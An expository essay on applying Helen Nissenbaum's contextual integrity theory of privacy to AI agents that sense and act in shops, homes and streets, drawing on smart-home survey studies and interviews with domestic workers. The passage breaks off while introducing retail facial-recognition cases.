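# Judging appropriate information flows for AI agents in stores, homes and cities

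## Contextual integrity and agents that sense and act in places

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004 and developed in a 2010 book. In her account, people have privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of its social context. Doctors may share what patients tell them with a specialist, for example, but not with the patients' employers. Nissenbaum built the theory around databases, toll tags and closed-circuit cameras. AI agents now operate in shops, homes and streets, where they collect far more information about people than a toll tag does and can also act on it. The theory can be used to judge what such agents record, infer, pass on and do, though it needs some extending to cover them.

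### Embedded agents

An embedded agent is an AI system that senses a physical place, reasons about what it senses, and can act there or send information from there. In a supermarket, it may be a robot that patrols the aisles looking for gaps on the shelves and films shoppers as it goes. In a home, it may be a vacuum cleaner that steers by camera and keeps a map of the rooms. On the street, it may be a driverless taxi. An agent's operator is the company, household or public body that runs it. A bystander is anyone the agent senses who neither owns it nor chose to use it, such as a shopper reaching past the robot, a dinner guest or a pedestrian at a crossing.

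Robotics researchers use the narrower term "embodied AI". *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in the field, applies it to learned agents that run a closed loop of perception, reasoning and action with their surroundings, and concentrates on robots and vehicles. A ceiling camera whose software messages a security guard would probably fall outside the survey because it has no wheels or arms, but it is still an embedded agent in the sense used here. It may matter little to the person on camera whether the picture triggers a motor or a message to a guard.

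The driverless taxi shows the full cycle. Its cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) sense whatever comes within range. Software infers objects and intentions from the signals, for example that a person at the kerb is about to step out. The car stores some of this, perhaps only for a second or perhaps in a lasting log, and acts by braking or steering. It also sends data elsewhere. Feng and colleagues describe this step as a separate cloud layer, which carries software updates to the vehicles and privacy-sensitive data between the fleet and the models its vehicles share. An image of someone's face could therefore end up far from where the car filmed it. Acting also changes what an agent senses next. For example, a household robot that turns towards a noise will film whoever made it.

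### The problem of privacy in public

Surveillance in public places was one of the problems that led Nissenbaum to develop contextual integrity. In *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, Nissenbaum (1998) observed that philosophers and lawyers had mostly focused on protecting intimate information and on protecting private citizens from the state. Meanwhile, retailers, mail-order firms and public agencies were collecting unremarkable facts in the open and combining them.

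Nissenbaum's main example was a CD-ROM that the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced in April 1990. It was to contain the names, addresses, marital status, incomes and buying habits of about 120 million people in the United States, with some of the data inferred. After around 30,000 letters of protest, the companies cancelled the project in January 1991. They blamed bad publicity and maintained that the product would not have violated privacy. It bothered Nissenbaum that the critics had no agreed account of why it would have. Without one, their victory was little help in the next case, and by 1998 ordinary commercial practice had gone well beyond what Lotus planned.

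She found three reasons why earlier theories had neglected the problem, which she labelled conceptual, normative and empirical. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 1)*, explains them with drivers and shoppers. The conceptual reason is that privacy seems to concern a private sphere, so recording a number plate, which is on public display, doesn't look like an intrusion. The normative reason is that facts from public places seem harmless one at a time, so when interests are balanced, a grocer's interest in well-stocked shelves easily outweighs a shopper's interest in keeping the contents of one basket private. The empirical reason is that the problem used to be rare. People on the road or in a shop could count on near-anonymity because nobody was keeping track. This last reason has aged worst, since a camera with an agent behind it can keep track all day at little cost.

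In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Nissenbaum discussed shopper cards, closed-circuit television and biometrics as cases where the prominent theories of privacy gave unsatisfactory answers. Her alternative drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who had argued that different spheres of life have their own standards for distributing goods. Nissenbaum argued that every part of life, including the street, also has norms about what information people may gather and pass on, and that these norms vary by context. She concluded that public surveillance violates a right to privacy because it violates contextual integrity, and that it amounts to injustice and even tyranny.

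### The five parameters

The 2004 theory had two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness governed what information people could fittingly reveal in a context, and norms of distribution governed how it could then be passed on. Zimmer's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005) illustrates the first kind with a medical visit, where it is appropriate to discuss a patient's physical condition but not their salary. The two kinds had merged by the time of *Privacy in Context* (Nissenbaum, 2007), a short essay that shares its main title with the 2010 book. Work on formalising the theory had shown that the type of information is a variable in a norm like any other.

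The book sets out the merged version, in passages that Internet2, a US research-network consortium, has posted. An information flow is a movement of information that five parameters describe:

- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender, who passes it on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the information type, such as a diagnosis, a salary or a location
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information passes

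(Some accounts count three parameters, because they put subject, sender and recipient together as "actors".)

*Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) illustrates the five parameters of an information flow with a mortgage application. The applicant is the subject, the credit bureau is the sender, the bank is the recipient, the fields of a credit report are the information type, and the transmission principle is "with the information subject's signed waiver". The flow would be different if the same report reached the bank without the waiver, or if the recipient were a prospective landlord. None of the parameters reduces to the others, which is why Nissenbaum thinks attempts to define privacy by one of them, such as the sensitivity of the information, were bound to fail.

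The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five, and Nissenbaum compares it to a sluice gate. Examples include consent, confidentiality (the recipient may not pass the information on), reciprocity (information goes both ways, as between friends), need, legal compulsion and sale. The actors are described by their roles. If a pharmacist lives next door to a customer, what is appropriate to share depends on whether they are dealing with each other as pharmacist and customer or as neighbors.

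A context is a sphere of social life, such as health care, shopping or family life, with its own roles, activities, purposes and norms. Its informational norms determine which flows of information are appropriate there. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) admits that her earlier work underplayed purposes, which she now says define a context. She also warns against treating contexts as places. A person in a pharmacy can be a shopper, a patient and somebody's daughter during a single visit.

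To assess a practice, one lists its information flows and compares them with existing norms. If a priest repeats a confession to an outsider, both the recipient and the transmission principle break the norms of confession. The disclosure is then a prima facie violation, which means that it departs from an existing norm but could still be found legitimate in a separate assessment.

Nissenbaum asks for all five values because people can interpret an incomplete description differently. She allows leaving out a value when the setting determines it. In health care, for instance, it is usually safe to assume that the subject is the patient. That assumption looks unsafe for embedded agents, because a camera in a clinic's waiting room also films patients' relatives, couriers and people who come in to ask for directions.

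Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who helped formalise the theory, has urged adding a sixth parameter, use, to the existing five. He points out that US health and financial privacy rules often depend on what the holder does with information. In the 2019 article, Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded, partly because a company can obtain data by buying the firm that holds it, even where rules restrict or forbid a transfer between the two. The Open University's teaching page *Contextual Integrity and the Privacy-Transparency Tradeoff* already lists purpose alongside the other five. Embedded agents strengthen Datta's case, since a shop can use the same footage to count stock and then to profile shoppers without sending it to anyone new. A workable compromise is to write the limit on use into the transmission principle, as in "for restocking only".

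### Secrecy, control and public places

The rival accounts of privacy often agree with contextual integrity about easy cases. They disagree with it when information moves and nobody minds, or when people mind very much even though the information was in plain view.

US taxpayers must report their earnings to the tax authority, and Nissenbaum sees no sacrifice of privacy in this because the flow of information is appropriate to its context. If privacy is secrecy, however, every flow of personal information reduces it, and these taxpayers give up privacy for public revenue. Nissenbaum suspects that people who talk of trading privacy for security or convenience nearly always define privacy as secrecy, and that this definition weakens their case for privacy from the start, since almost everything useful requires information to move. She grants that the secrecy definition has the advantage of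 being clear. An engineer can check whether data left a device more easily than whether it should have.

The view of privacy as control has been more influential in policy. In the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov quotes Charles Fried's definition of privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves". Notice-and-consent rules put this view into practice. On Nissenbaum's account, control by the subject is only one transmission principle among many, so the two views can differ in both directions. A witness under oath loses control by having to answer, but this doesn't violate privacy because courtroom norms compel testimony. Conversely, a voter might willingly let an employer watch them mark their ballot. A pure control theory has no grounds to object, since the voter has exercised control. But the secret ballot protects citizens from pressure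 and vote buying and gives each of them an equal voice, and it could not do this if individual voters could waive it.

Consent also has practical problems. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) argues that notice and consent wrongly assumes people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. The paper is about websites, where people can at least click a button to agree. Someone who walks past a delivery robot has not agreed to anything, and shoppers who object to the terms on a sign at a shop door can do little except shop elsewhere.

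The distinction between public and private places matters most for embedded agents, because so many of them work in public. Nissenbaum argues that ten people who glimpse your shopping basket on ten occasions are not equivalent to one party that records and stores all ten. The place and the type of information are the same, but the recipient and the terms of the flow have changed. This is a reply to the usual argument that recording your basket does you no wrong because anyone in the shop can see what is in it. A video camera in a public square also changes the flow, by removing reciprocity. Passers-by can see one another, but people on camera cannot see who is watching them.

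The 2007 essay's most detailed example is about road tolls. A toll collector who took cash might remember a car's colour, the number of people in it and the rough time of day, but would soon forget them. A radio toll tag sends an identity number to a database that permanently stores past trips and credit card details, which many people besides the collector can access. Nearly every parameter of the information flow has changed, but a test based only on whether the place is public would not detect this, because the driver is equally visible in both cases.

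Sorting information itself into public and private works no better. Nissenbaum gives the example of marital status, which is appropriate to ask about on a date but not in an interview for a bank manager's job.

A rival account of privacy covers some cases that contextual integrity does not. The same lecture slides quote the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, who defined privacy as a limit on others' access to a person and counted attention and physical proximity as kinds of access. Under this definition, a robot that comes too close to someone may well violate their privacy even if it records nothing. Contextual integrity concerns only information, so it doesn't apply if no information flows.

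### A customer in a pharmacy

In an invented example, a pharmacy runs an agent with ceiling cameras and a small wheeled robot that fetches items and answers customers' questions. A young woman stops in front of the pregnancy tests for about two minutes. She takes down a box, puts it back and goes to look at shampoo. The agent could match her to her loyalty card from earlier visits to the till. Twenty minutes after she leaves, a man comes in, tells the robot he is her brother, and asks whether she has been in today and what she was looking for.

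The table writes out what the agent could record, infer and tell him. The customer is the subject throughout.

| What the agent could do | Sender | Recipient | Information type | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the aisle | The agent's cameras | The pharmacy, as operator | Her image, where she stood and for how long | Automatic, with a sign at the door |
| Record the handling of the box | The agent's cameras | Staff who restock shelves | That someone took down a test and put it back | For restocking only |
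| Infer a reason for the pause | The agent | The pharmacy, as operator | That she may be pregnant, or worried that she is | Without her knowledge |
| Match her to her loyalty card | The agent | The pharmacy's marketing staff | Her name, past purchases and possible pregnancy | Under the terms of the loyalty scheme |
| Confirm the visit | The robot | The man, as a relative | That she was in the shop, and when | On request, with no check on who he is |
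| Describe the visit | The robot | The man, as a relative | Which shelf she stopped at | On request, with no check on who he is |
| Pass on the inference | The robot | The man, as a relative | That she may be pregnant | On request, with no check on who he is |

Several of these entries are open to dispute. The cameras are an odd choice of sender when the agent records the aisle, but the customer did not deliberately send anything either. The record of the box being handled barely has a subject until someone links it to the video. The inference may be false, since she could have been shopping for a friend or waiting for a bus. It also changes the type of information, from a fact about shopping to a possible pregnancy, which is a fact about health. The man's role is disputable too, because he is another customer to the pharmacy but, if he is telling the truth, a brother in the family.

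### What a chatbot does not have to deal with

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, define advanced AI assistants as agents with a natural-language interface that plan and carry out actions on a user's behalf, in line with that user's expectations. They list the privacy norms for assistants' dealings with people and with one another as an open question. Even so, appropriate information flows are initially easier to judge for a text-based assistant than for the pharmacy's agent, because most of the information the assistant holds came from a user who typed it in or gave it access to a mailbox.

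The pharmacy's cameras run whether or not anyone has asked for anything. When the man asks his question, the agent may already have the answer, because it was filming before there was any reason to think this visit would matter. A text assistant can also build up a long history, but that history usually begins with someone's request.

An email assistant also handles plenty of information about people who never chose to use it, such as everyone who writes to its user, so the difference with bystanders is one of degree. People who send an email have at least written to someone and have some idea of who will read it. The woman in the aisle sent no message, may never have spoken to the robot, and has no account settings for the agent to consult.

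Physical acts can also reveal information. Suppose the robot notices her hesitation, rolls over to the pregnancy tests and stops beside her to help. Without the robot sending a message or opening a file, everyone in the aisle can now see which shelf she is standing at and that the robot took her for a buyer. In this flow, the robot is the sender, the recipients are whoever happens to be looking, and nobody chose the transmission principle. A filter that checks an agent's outgoing text would miss it. Feng and colleagues similarly point out that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead a robot to move dangerously. A robot can also reveal information about someone who isn't nearby. If it parks outside a house with a pharmacy's name on its side, the neighbours learn something about whoever lives there.

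## Which norms apply in a place, and how they are measured

Most places hold several contexts at once, and a flow that is appropriate in one may be inappropriate in another. In the pharmacy, for example, the man who asks about the young woman's visit could be asking as a customer or as her brother, and the place itself doesn't settle which. An operator that writes one set of rules for "the shop" or "the home" will get cases like this wrong. The operator has to work out which contexts a flow belongs to, then find evidence of what people in those contexts regard as appropriate. Researchers have mostly gathered that evidence with surveys, which are good at showing what people accept on average but much worse at showing why.

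### One place, several contexts

A family home is also a workplace when a cleaner is there, and a place of medical care when a nurse visits or an elderly resident reports symptoms through a smart speaker. In a supermarket, a camera that detects gaps on the shelves also records how fast an employee fills them, and films children brought by their parents. A single frame can therefore contain information about shopping, employment and family life.

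He, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK who were around AI-driven cameras or speakers in their employers' homes and used such devices in their own. The researchers analysed the interviews using Communication Privacy Management, a theory about whom people treat as owners of information and what rules they set for sharing it. The workers' accounts can still be used to test whether rules tied to a place would be enough.

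One live-in worker described a camera that detects motion and crying, and that once turned to face her while she was holding the crying baby. For the parents, this is an ordinary family information flow, with the baby as the subject and a parent as the recipient. But the camera also captures the worker, and for her the recipient is an employer. Some workers feared that employers would use the alerts to measure how quickly they responded, or would consult the logs in a dispute about the quality of care. A rule that parents may watch their own nursery covers the flow about the baby but does not settle whether the flow about the worker is appropriate.

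Dividing the house into rooms helps only a little in deciding which norms apply. Some workers accepted cameras in hallways as necessary for safety, and several recognized that footage might one day prove they had done their job well. Bedrooms were different, because a live-in nanny sleeps and rests in hers and has no work to check at night, even though the room is part of her employer's house. One nanny had worked in a house with cameras in the room where she slept. The context of a living room can also change within an hour, such as when the same nanny finishes her shift and stays on the sofa to ring her family.

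People's roles also change. A few workers told the researchers that employers asked them to check what the children, mostly aged 6 to 12, had said to a smart speaker. A nanny who reads a child's question in a log on the parents' instructions is acting as a monitor, rather than as a carer who overhears it while making lunch, and the child may have had no idea that she would read it. An employer can also keep a worker's information after the job ends. In one household, the speaker still held a previous worker's name, which made her successor wonder what it would keep about her.

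These are 18 people's own accounts, and He and colleagues neither inspected the devices nor interviewed the employers. The study can't show how common such practices are. But even rare cases are enough to show that a rule based on place fails, and in nearly all of these cases the roles of the people involved explain what went wrong better than the room does.

When two contexts apply, an agent doesn't always have to choose between them. A camera in a worker's bathroom breaks the norms of both employment and hospitality. In the nursery, the agent could tell the parents that the baby is crying and keep no record of how the worker responded, which would serve the family without creating a new flow between employee and employer. Cases are harder when the flows can't be separated. If parents suspect that a nanny is mistreating the baby, they will want the video, which will show her whole working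 day. Listing the five parameters for each context reveals this conflict but doesn't resolve it.

### What role the agent fills

The description of an information flow also needs to include the agent's role. Suppose a cleaner tells a household robot that she has hurt her back, so that it will carry the laundry upstairs. If the robot counts as the recipient, she has told only the robot. If it counts as a channel, she has told whoever can read its records, which may include her employer and the manufacturer.

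Researchers have classified similar devices in different ways. In *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018) treated smart speakers and other household devices as senders. Abdi, Zhan and colleagues (2021) did the same in *Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants*, reasoning that a voice assistant automatically passes on whatever it hears after its wake word, or after waking by mistake. For *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026) studied five older adults who had Amazon speakers at home. After some debate, the researchers classified the assistant as a communication medium, like a telephone. They therefore described the older person as the sender and "via the assistant" as a transmission principle.

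The telephone comparison is useful because it draws attention to whoever is at the other end. People who think of the device itself as the listener have little reason to ask who else can hear what they say. By default, Amazon saves what people say to its Alexa assistant in the account linked to the device, so a relative or helper who has the password may be able to listen. The five participants did not know who could access their data, and they found it hard to tell the assistant's built-in functions from other companies' apps.

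Unlike a telephone, the pharmacy's robot determines whether the man gets an answer and what the answer contains. If the robot were only a channel, the flow would have no sender, since no employee chose to disclose anything. It therefore seems best to describe an agent as a channel when it carries what somebody asked it to carry, and as a sender when it selects the content or the recipient. Either way, the description should also name the operator and anyone else with access, because the cleaner would care about those recipients.

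The operator is easy to overlook, and the word "agent" makes this more likely. A panel that included Nissenbaum discussed the problem at a meeting of contextual-integrity researchers in June 2026. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) records a recurring view that the word carries assumptions that can obscure who is acting, whose interests the system serves and where the data goes. Talk of autonomous agents may lead users to overestimate their own control and overlook the company's control and commercial incentives. The cleaner's robot, for example, belongs to her employer, and neither the employer nor the manufacturer put it there to look after her interests, even though it may feel like a colleague to her.

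Identifying an agent's operator can be difficult. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia. They point out that one agent may combine a model, the software that directs it, plug-ins, a memory and sub-agents, all from different parties, whereas laws such as the EU AI Act assign duties to particular roles, including provider and deployer. A family that buys a household robot is its operator in the everyday sense, but may not know which company's model interprets the pictures it takes.

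### An argument that contextual integrity fails for agents

At the same symposium, participants repeatedly questioned whether consent, regulation and even contextual integrity itself can cope with systems that connect so many contexts. Spelled out as an argument, the doubt runs as follows:

1. Contextual integrity judges a flow by comparing it with the norms of its context, so it needs a context with settled norms.
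2. An embedded agent's flows cross several contexts, including some that nobody can foresee when the agent senses something.
3. The agent's presence changes what people in a place expect, so the norms shift along with the practice they are supposed to judge.
4. Many of the agent's flows therefore have no settled norm to be compared with.
5. So contextual integrity yields no verdict on them.

The third premise is the most troubling because, if it held without limit, an operator could make any practice appropriate by keeping it up for long enough. The premise does have some support. *Contextual Integrity as a Gauge for Governing Knowledge Commons*, a book chapter, describes the norms for digital personal assistants as "only just emerging". In one of the studies that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise, Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty interviewed 19 high-school students, who often assumed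 a platform was safe because their school had adopted it.

The measured effect of living with devices is small, however. Apthorpe and colleagues compared people who owned a smart-home device with people who did not. On a scale from −2 to +2, owners were more lenient by at most 0.17 points on average, and there was no condition that one group accepted on average and the other rejected. Even this gap may exist because people who are already more lenient are more likely to buy such devices. Researchers would need to repeat surveys over several years to show whether agents weaken norms.

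The second premise is true, but some norms still apply to a flow that crosses contexts. Often the flow breaks the norms of the context it left, as when a pharmacy tells someone outside that a customer may be pregnant. Contextual integrity works rather well for finding such crossings. Zihao Huang and Quinn Waeiss used it to examine 52 research proposals that had gone through an ethics review at Stanford University. They identified 23 distinct flows, 17 of which crossed contexts, often through later use of the data. Only 19 of the proposals explicitly discussed privacy.

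The first premise is too strong. A new practice can violate a settled norm, as the example of the worker's bathroom shows. Where there is no usable norm, Nissenbaum's theory still applies, because its separate assessment of legitimacy considers the interests, values and purposes at stake. The argument does succeed against an agent built to look up and obey the norm for each flow, since that agent will sometimes find no norm and at other times find two that conflict. This matters because such a lookup is what an engineer would most like to have.

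Several researchers at the symposium proposed supplements that would help at these points. Noah Apthorpe suggested pairing contextual integrity with data minimisation, the EU law principle that personal data should be limited to what is necessary for a purpose. This test can work without a settled norm. A nursery camera meant to report crying does not need to store video of the nanny, whatever people expect of nursery cameras. The weakness of data minimisation is that the operator usually states the purpose, and "improving our service" can make almost any data seem necessary. Contextual integrity provides a check because it depends on what people in the context would expect, though companies can manipulate expectations too, which Apthorpe calls "context gaming".

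Ece Gumusel and Madelyn Sanfilippo developed Multiverse Privacy Theory to address uncertainty about the context itself. It assigns each flow probabilities across different combinations of circumstances, which they call privacy universes, instead of a single yes or no. They tested it on 500 people's answers to 96 scenarios about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. An agent in the pharmacy might use a similar method to see how much its judgment depends on whether the man really is the customer's brother. But the theory predicts how people will judge a flow, and a flow most people approve of can still wrong the person it is about. The scenarios also didn't concern physical places.

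*Contextual Integrity as a Gauge for Governing Knowledge Commons* matches the theory's parameters with those of the institutional grammar, a scheme political scientists use to write out rules. The grammar also covers whether a rule requires, permits or forbids something and what happens to those who break it. These additions are useful while norms are still forming. For example, a household's only rule about cameras may be one that the employer made and can break without consequence. Writing out the rule in the grammar will show this, which a list of the theory's five parameters would miss.

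Sophia Wushanley would revise the theory more deeply, by treating privacy as a restriction on flows that other goods can outweigh. Suppose a doctor warns someone who may have caught a patient's disease. On Nissenbaum's account, the patient loses no privacy if the disclosure is appropriate, while on Wushanley's the patient loses some, though the loss may be justified. Her account more naturally describes the case of the parents who want the nursery video, because the nanny loses something even if they are right to watch, but it leaves open how to weigh that loss.

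All these proposals keep the description of who sends what to whom and on what terms. Dropping it seems unlikely to help, because data minimisation and Wushanley's weighing also need it.

### How a vignette survey works

In a vignette survey, researchers systematically vary short descriptions of information flows and ask people how acceptable each one is. Apthorpe and colleagues used this method for smart homes, and later studies have adapted it.

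1. Choose values for the parameters. The researchers picked eight senders (among them a door lock, a security camera and a refrigerator), eight recipients, nine types of information and twelve transmission principles, plus "no condition" as a baseline. The subject was always the device's owner.
2. Combine the values and discard combinations that make little sense, such as a refrigerator that reports its owner's heart rate. This left 3,840 flows.
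3. Share the flows out, since nobody can rate thousands. The researchers made 48 sets, each with a single device and a single type of information, and gave each respondent one set. Respondents rated 82 flows, beginning with the unconditional ones so that the conditions would not colour those answers.
4. Ask for ratings from "completely unacceptable" (−2) to "completely acceptable" (+2), with a hidden check that people are reading the questions.
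5. Average the ratings, and test whether flows that differ in only one parameter get significantly different scores.

A typical question is whether a fitness tracker may send its owner's exercise routine to the owner's doctor. Another adds "if its owner has given consent", and the difference between the two scores measures how much consent matters in that flow. The researchers recruited 2,000 adults in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and kept the 1,731 who passed the check. The survey took less than six hours and cost $2,800, so a manufacturer could easily afford one before releasing a product.

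### What the surveys have found

Respondents in the 2018 survey rated most flows as unacceptable. Their ratings depended far more on who received the information and under what condition (the transmission principle) than on which device sent it or what it was about. Average scores for pairs of recipient and transmission principle ranged from −1.53 to 1.38, whereas those for pairs of device and information type ranged only from −0.87 to −0.23. Only the owner's consent produced a positive average with every recipient, between 0.58 and 1.38. Flows scored lower when the information was used for advertising or stored indefinitely than when no condition was given. Anonymity changed the ratings significantly in fewer than 10% of comparisons, while consent, notification and emergencies each did so in at least 85%.

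The device's function had a modest influence. People objected less to a refrigerator reporting eating habits (−0.35) than to other devices reporting them (−0.73 to −0.53). This is some evidence that people judge a flow partly by whether it fits the sending device's purpose, although Apthorpe and colleagues caution that the effect was small and inconsistent.

Abdi and colleagues studied voice assistants, which pass information to many outside companies through add-on apps called skills. Their 1,738 participants, about half of whom used such assistants, each answered 24 of 120 scenarios. Each scenario listed several recipients or conditions to rate, giving 292,478 ratings in all. The recipient again mattered most. Leaving neutral answers aside, participants accepted about 71% of flows to a partner but rejected about 88% of flows to neighbours, 86% to advertising agencies and 80% to skills that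 had no use for the information. For example, they accepted a person's email going to a skill that reads out emails, but not to a music skill.

In this study, the second most important parameter was the type of information when the recipient was another person, and the transmission principle when the recipient was a company or the police. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the transmission principle matters more with organisations because organisations process data. This may be right, but the study's design also favoured that result. For organisations, participants rated conditions such as confidentiality and deletion, while for partners and neighbours the only condition that varied was whether the scenario stated a purpose.

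Both surveys asked about information that belongs to the device's owner or user. In *Who Cares?*, Frik, Zhan and colleagues (2025) studied only flows of information about bystanders. They asked 761 people in the United States to imagine a smart camera, speaker or door lock in its owner's home, and to take the role of either the owner or a bystander. The home was a shared flat, a friend's house, an Airbnb rental or the workplace of a domestic worker.

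| Survey | Respondents | Whose information | What affected ratings most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apthorpe and colleagues | 1,731 | The device's owner | Recipient and transmission principle |
| Abdi and colleagues | 1,738 | The person speaking to the assistant | Recipient, then information type (people) or transmission principle (organisations) |
| Frik and colleagues | 761 | A bystander | Recipient and purpose |

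Ratings depended mainly on the recipient and on the purpose of sharing, which the theory would count as part of the transmission principle. The odds of a more favourable rating were 82% lower if the data went to the owner's friends and family instead of the owner, and 59% lower if it went to a government body. They were 82% lower if the purpose was monitoring work instead of keeping people in the home safe. Helping to investigate a crime was the only purpose rated more favourably than safety.

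Whether the owner had told the bystander about the device made no significant difference, although notification was among the most powerful conditions in the 2018 survey. Frik and colleagues wonder whether disclosure matters less for sharing data than for collecting it. The layout of the questions may also have affected the result. In 2018 each respondent saw "if its owner is notified" in a table next to other conditions, which invited comparison, whereas in 2025 each respondent saw only one level of disclosure and never learned that there were others. If layout can have such an effect, operators should be careful about quoting any single score as the strength of a norm.

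Some studies from the 2026 symposium go beyond household gadgets. Muhammad Hassan and Masooda Bashir asked people about connected heart monitors and found that their judgments depended heavily on whether the data went to a clinician, a relative, a vendor or an insurer. Isaac Haizel and Madelyn Sanfilippo studied the smartwatches and tags parents use to track children outside the home. What people thought appropriate varied with the child's age, the surroundings, the perceived risk and family relationships.

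Applying these findings to a shop or a street requires asking new questions about those settings. In the smart-home survey, immediate family was, on average, the most acceptable recipient. An agent that applied this result in the pharmacy might tell the customer's brother about the pregnancy tests. Relatives already know much about one another's habits at home, but a woman may buy a test in a shop precisely so that her family won't find out.

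### What acceptance scores cannot show

In one of their statistical models, Frik and colleagues found that the odds of a favourable rating were 166% higher for flows in domestic work than for flows in shared housing. They suggest that the balance of power explains part of the difference. Respondents may have thought that employers are entitled to the data, or just that a cleaner is in no position to object, and the score would be the same either way. The result therefore does not by itself show that norms allow employers to share much more about a cleaner than a tenant may share about a housemate.

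He and colleagues' interviews with workers show that consent to monitoring can mean little. Several workers felt unable to refuse jobs in heavily monitored homes because they might lose their income or visa, or be blacklisted by the agency that placed them. Their contracts often mentioned only "CCTV" or "security systems", which could cover a camera that detects sounds and assesses behaviour. The researchers call the consent of workers in this position "largely nominal". One nanny handed over her phone for inspection as soon as her employer asked, having seen a colleague slapped in the same situation.

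This complicates the clearest result in the literature, the high scores for consent. People who tick "acceptable" next to "if its owner has given consent" are probably picturing an owner who could have said no. An employer who cites those scores to justify filming a nanny would be applying them to a situation the respondents never considered.

Compulsion can also be milder. The high-school students in Chanenson and Chetty's interviews were mostly comfortable with how their schools handled academic data, but they had to use the software, so their comfort may have been compliance. Resignation does not always raise scores, though, since in a survey about AI-generated inferences and predictions, people who felt more resigned about their digital privacy rated the flows as less appropriate. Someone who has given up resisting a practice may still condemn it on an anonymous form, so it would help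 to ask separately whether people approve of a flow and whether they could refuse it.

People may also approve of a flow because they understand it poorly. When Cuadra and colleagues first asked their five participants about privacy, the participants expressed little worry. The researchers then laid out flows with cards, one for each parameter, adapted to how each person used the speaker. Participants sorted a flow as appropriate or inappropriate, then reconsidered it after the researcher added a condition, such as someone selling the information. They raised more specific concerns in these sessions, which lasted between 52 minutes and more than two hours. Five people are too few to establish a norm, but the change in their answers suggests that a quick rating of an unfamiliar flow may not be stable.

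Averages also hide disagreement. If nine residents of a house each rate a kitchen camera at +1 and their cleaner rates it at −2, the average is 0.7, which looks like approval. Bystanders will often be outnumbered like this, and some surveys leave out their information entirely. The 2018 survey covered only owners' information. The survey of voice assistants included housekeepers only as people who might learn something about the household, so it did not cover what the household might learn about them.

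Giving respondents the bystander's role is an improvement, and it revealed less disagreement than one might expect, since the overall difference between people in the two roles was not statistically significant. On particular questions, though, Frik and colleagues found that the roles did differ. Of those who played owners, 44% thought it acceptable for owners to share bystanders' data, compared with 25% of those who played bystanders. Those who played owners were also twice as likely to think that bystanders needed no privacy controls (12% against 6%). Owners choose the settings, so their opinion takes effect. The respondents who played bystanders had also only imagined being a guest or a domestic worker for 15 minutes, without a job or a room at stake.

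Such surveys may not measure norms at all. An informational norm belongs to a group, and Frik and colleagues acknowledge that questions about "you" may draw out personal preferences instead. A shopper might not mind being filmed but still believe shops shouldn't film people. Asking "would most people here think this was acceptable?" alongside "would you mind?" would help separate the two. Operators should also report the answers of customers, staff and other bystanders separately, particularly if they plan to build the scores into an agent's rules or use them to grade its behaviour.

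## When existing norms are missing or wrong

A flow can match every existing norm and still be wrong. Suppose a village chemist has always told husbands what their wives buy, and everyone in the village expects it. A pharmacy robot that did the same would fit the local norm, and would probably score well in a vignette survey there, but the wives would still have good reason to object. Departing from existing norms can also be right. Shoppers may expect a supermarket to search their loyalty-card records only for marketing, but a supermarket that searches them to warn customers about contaminated spinach is probably right to do so. Under contextual integrity, whether a flow matches existing norms is therefore a separate question from whether those norms, or a practice that departs from them, are legitimate.

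### Nissenbaum's procedure

Nissenbaum's 2010 book sets out a procedure for judging a new practice. In condensed form, it has five steps:

1. Describe the new flow, by naming the context and the five parameters.
2. Find the departure. If any parameter differs from what the established norm allows, the flow is a prima facie violation.
3. Weigh the interests of the people affected, including what each of them stands to gain or lose.
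4. Weigh wider values, such as fairness, liberty and the balance of power between the parties.
5. Consider the purposes of the context, and whether the new practice serves them better or worse than the old norm did.

If the context has no norm for a flow, step 2 gives no result and the judgment rests on the last three steps.

Step 5 is more distinctive than steps 3 and 4, which would be part of any careful ethical review. For example, patients who expect their employers to hear about a diagnosis may stop telling doctors their symptoms, so a leak harms health care as well as the patient. However, the procedure doesn't specify how much violence against staff would justify scanning how many customers, so two people can follow it conscientiously and reach opposite verdicts.

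### Facial recognition at the shop door

Facial recognition against shop theft is a good case because regulators in three countries have examined it in detail. The software turns measurements of each face on camera into a set of numbers (a template) and compares it with the templates of people on a watchlist. If two templates are close enough, staff receive an alert and decide what to do.

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020, according to a complaint that the Federal Trade Commission announced in December 2023. The Australian hardware chain Bunnings used it in 63 stores between 2018 and 2021, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons' *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*. Kmart, a discount chain, used it in 28 Australian stores to catch people claiming refunds on goods they had never bought.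 In New Zealand, the supermarket group Foodstuffs North Island ran a seven-month trial in 25 shops in 2024. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* explains that the Commissioner had recommended the trial and monitored it.

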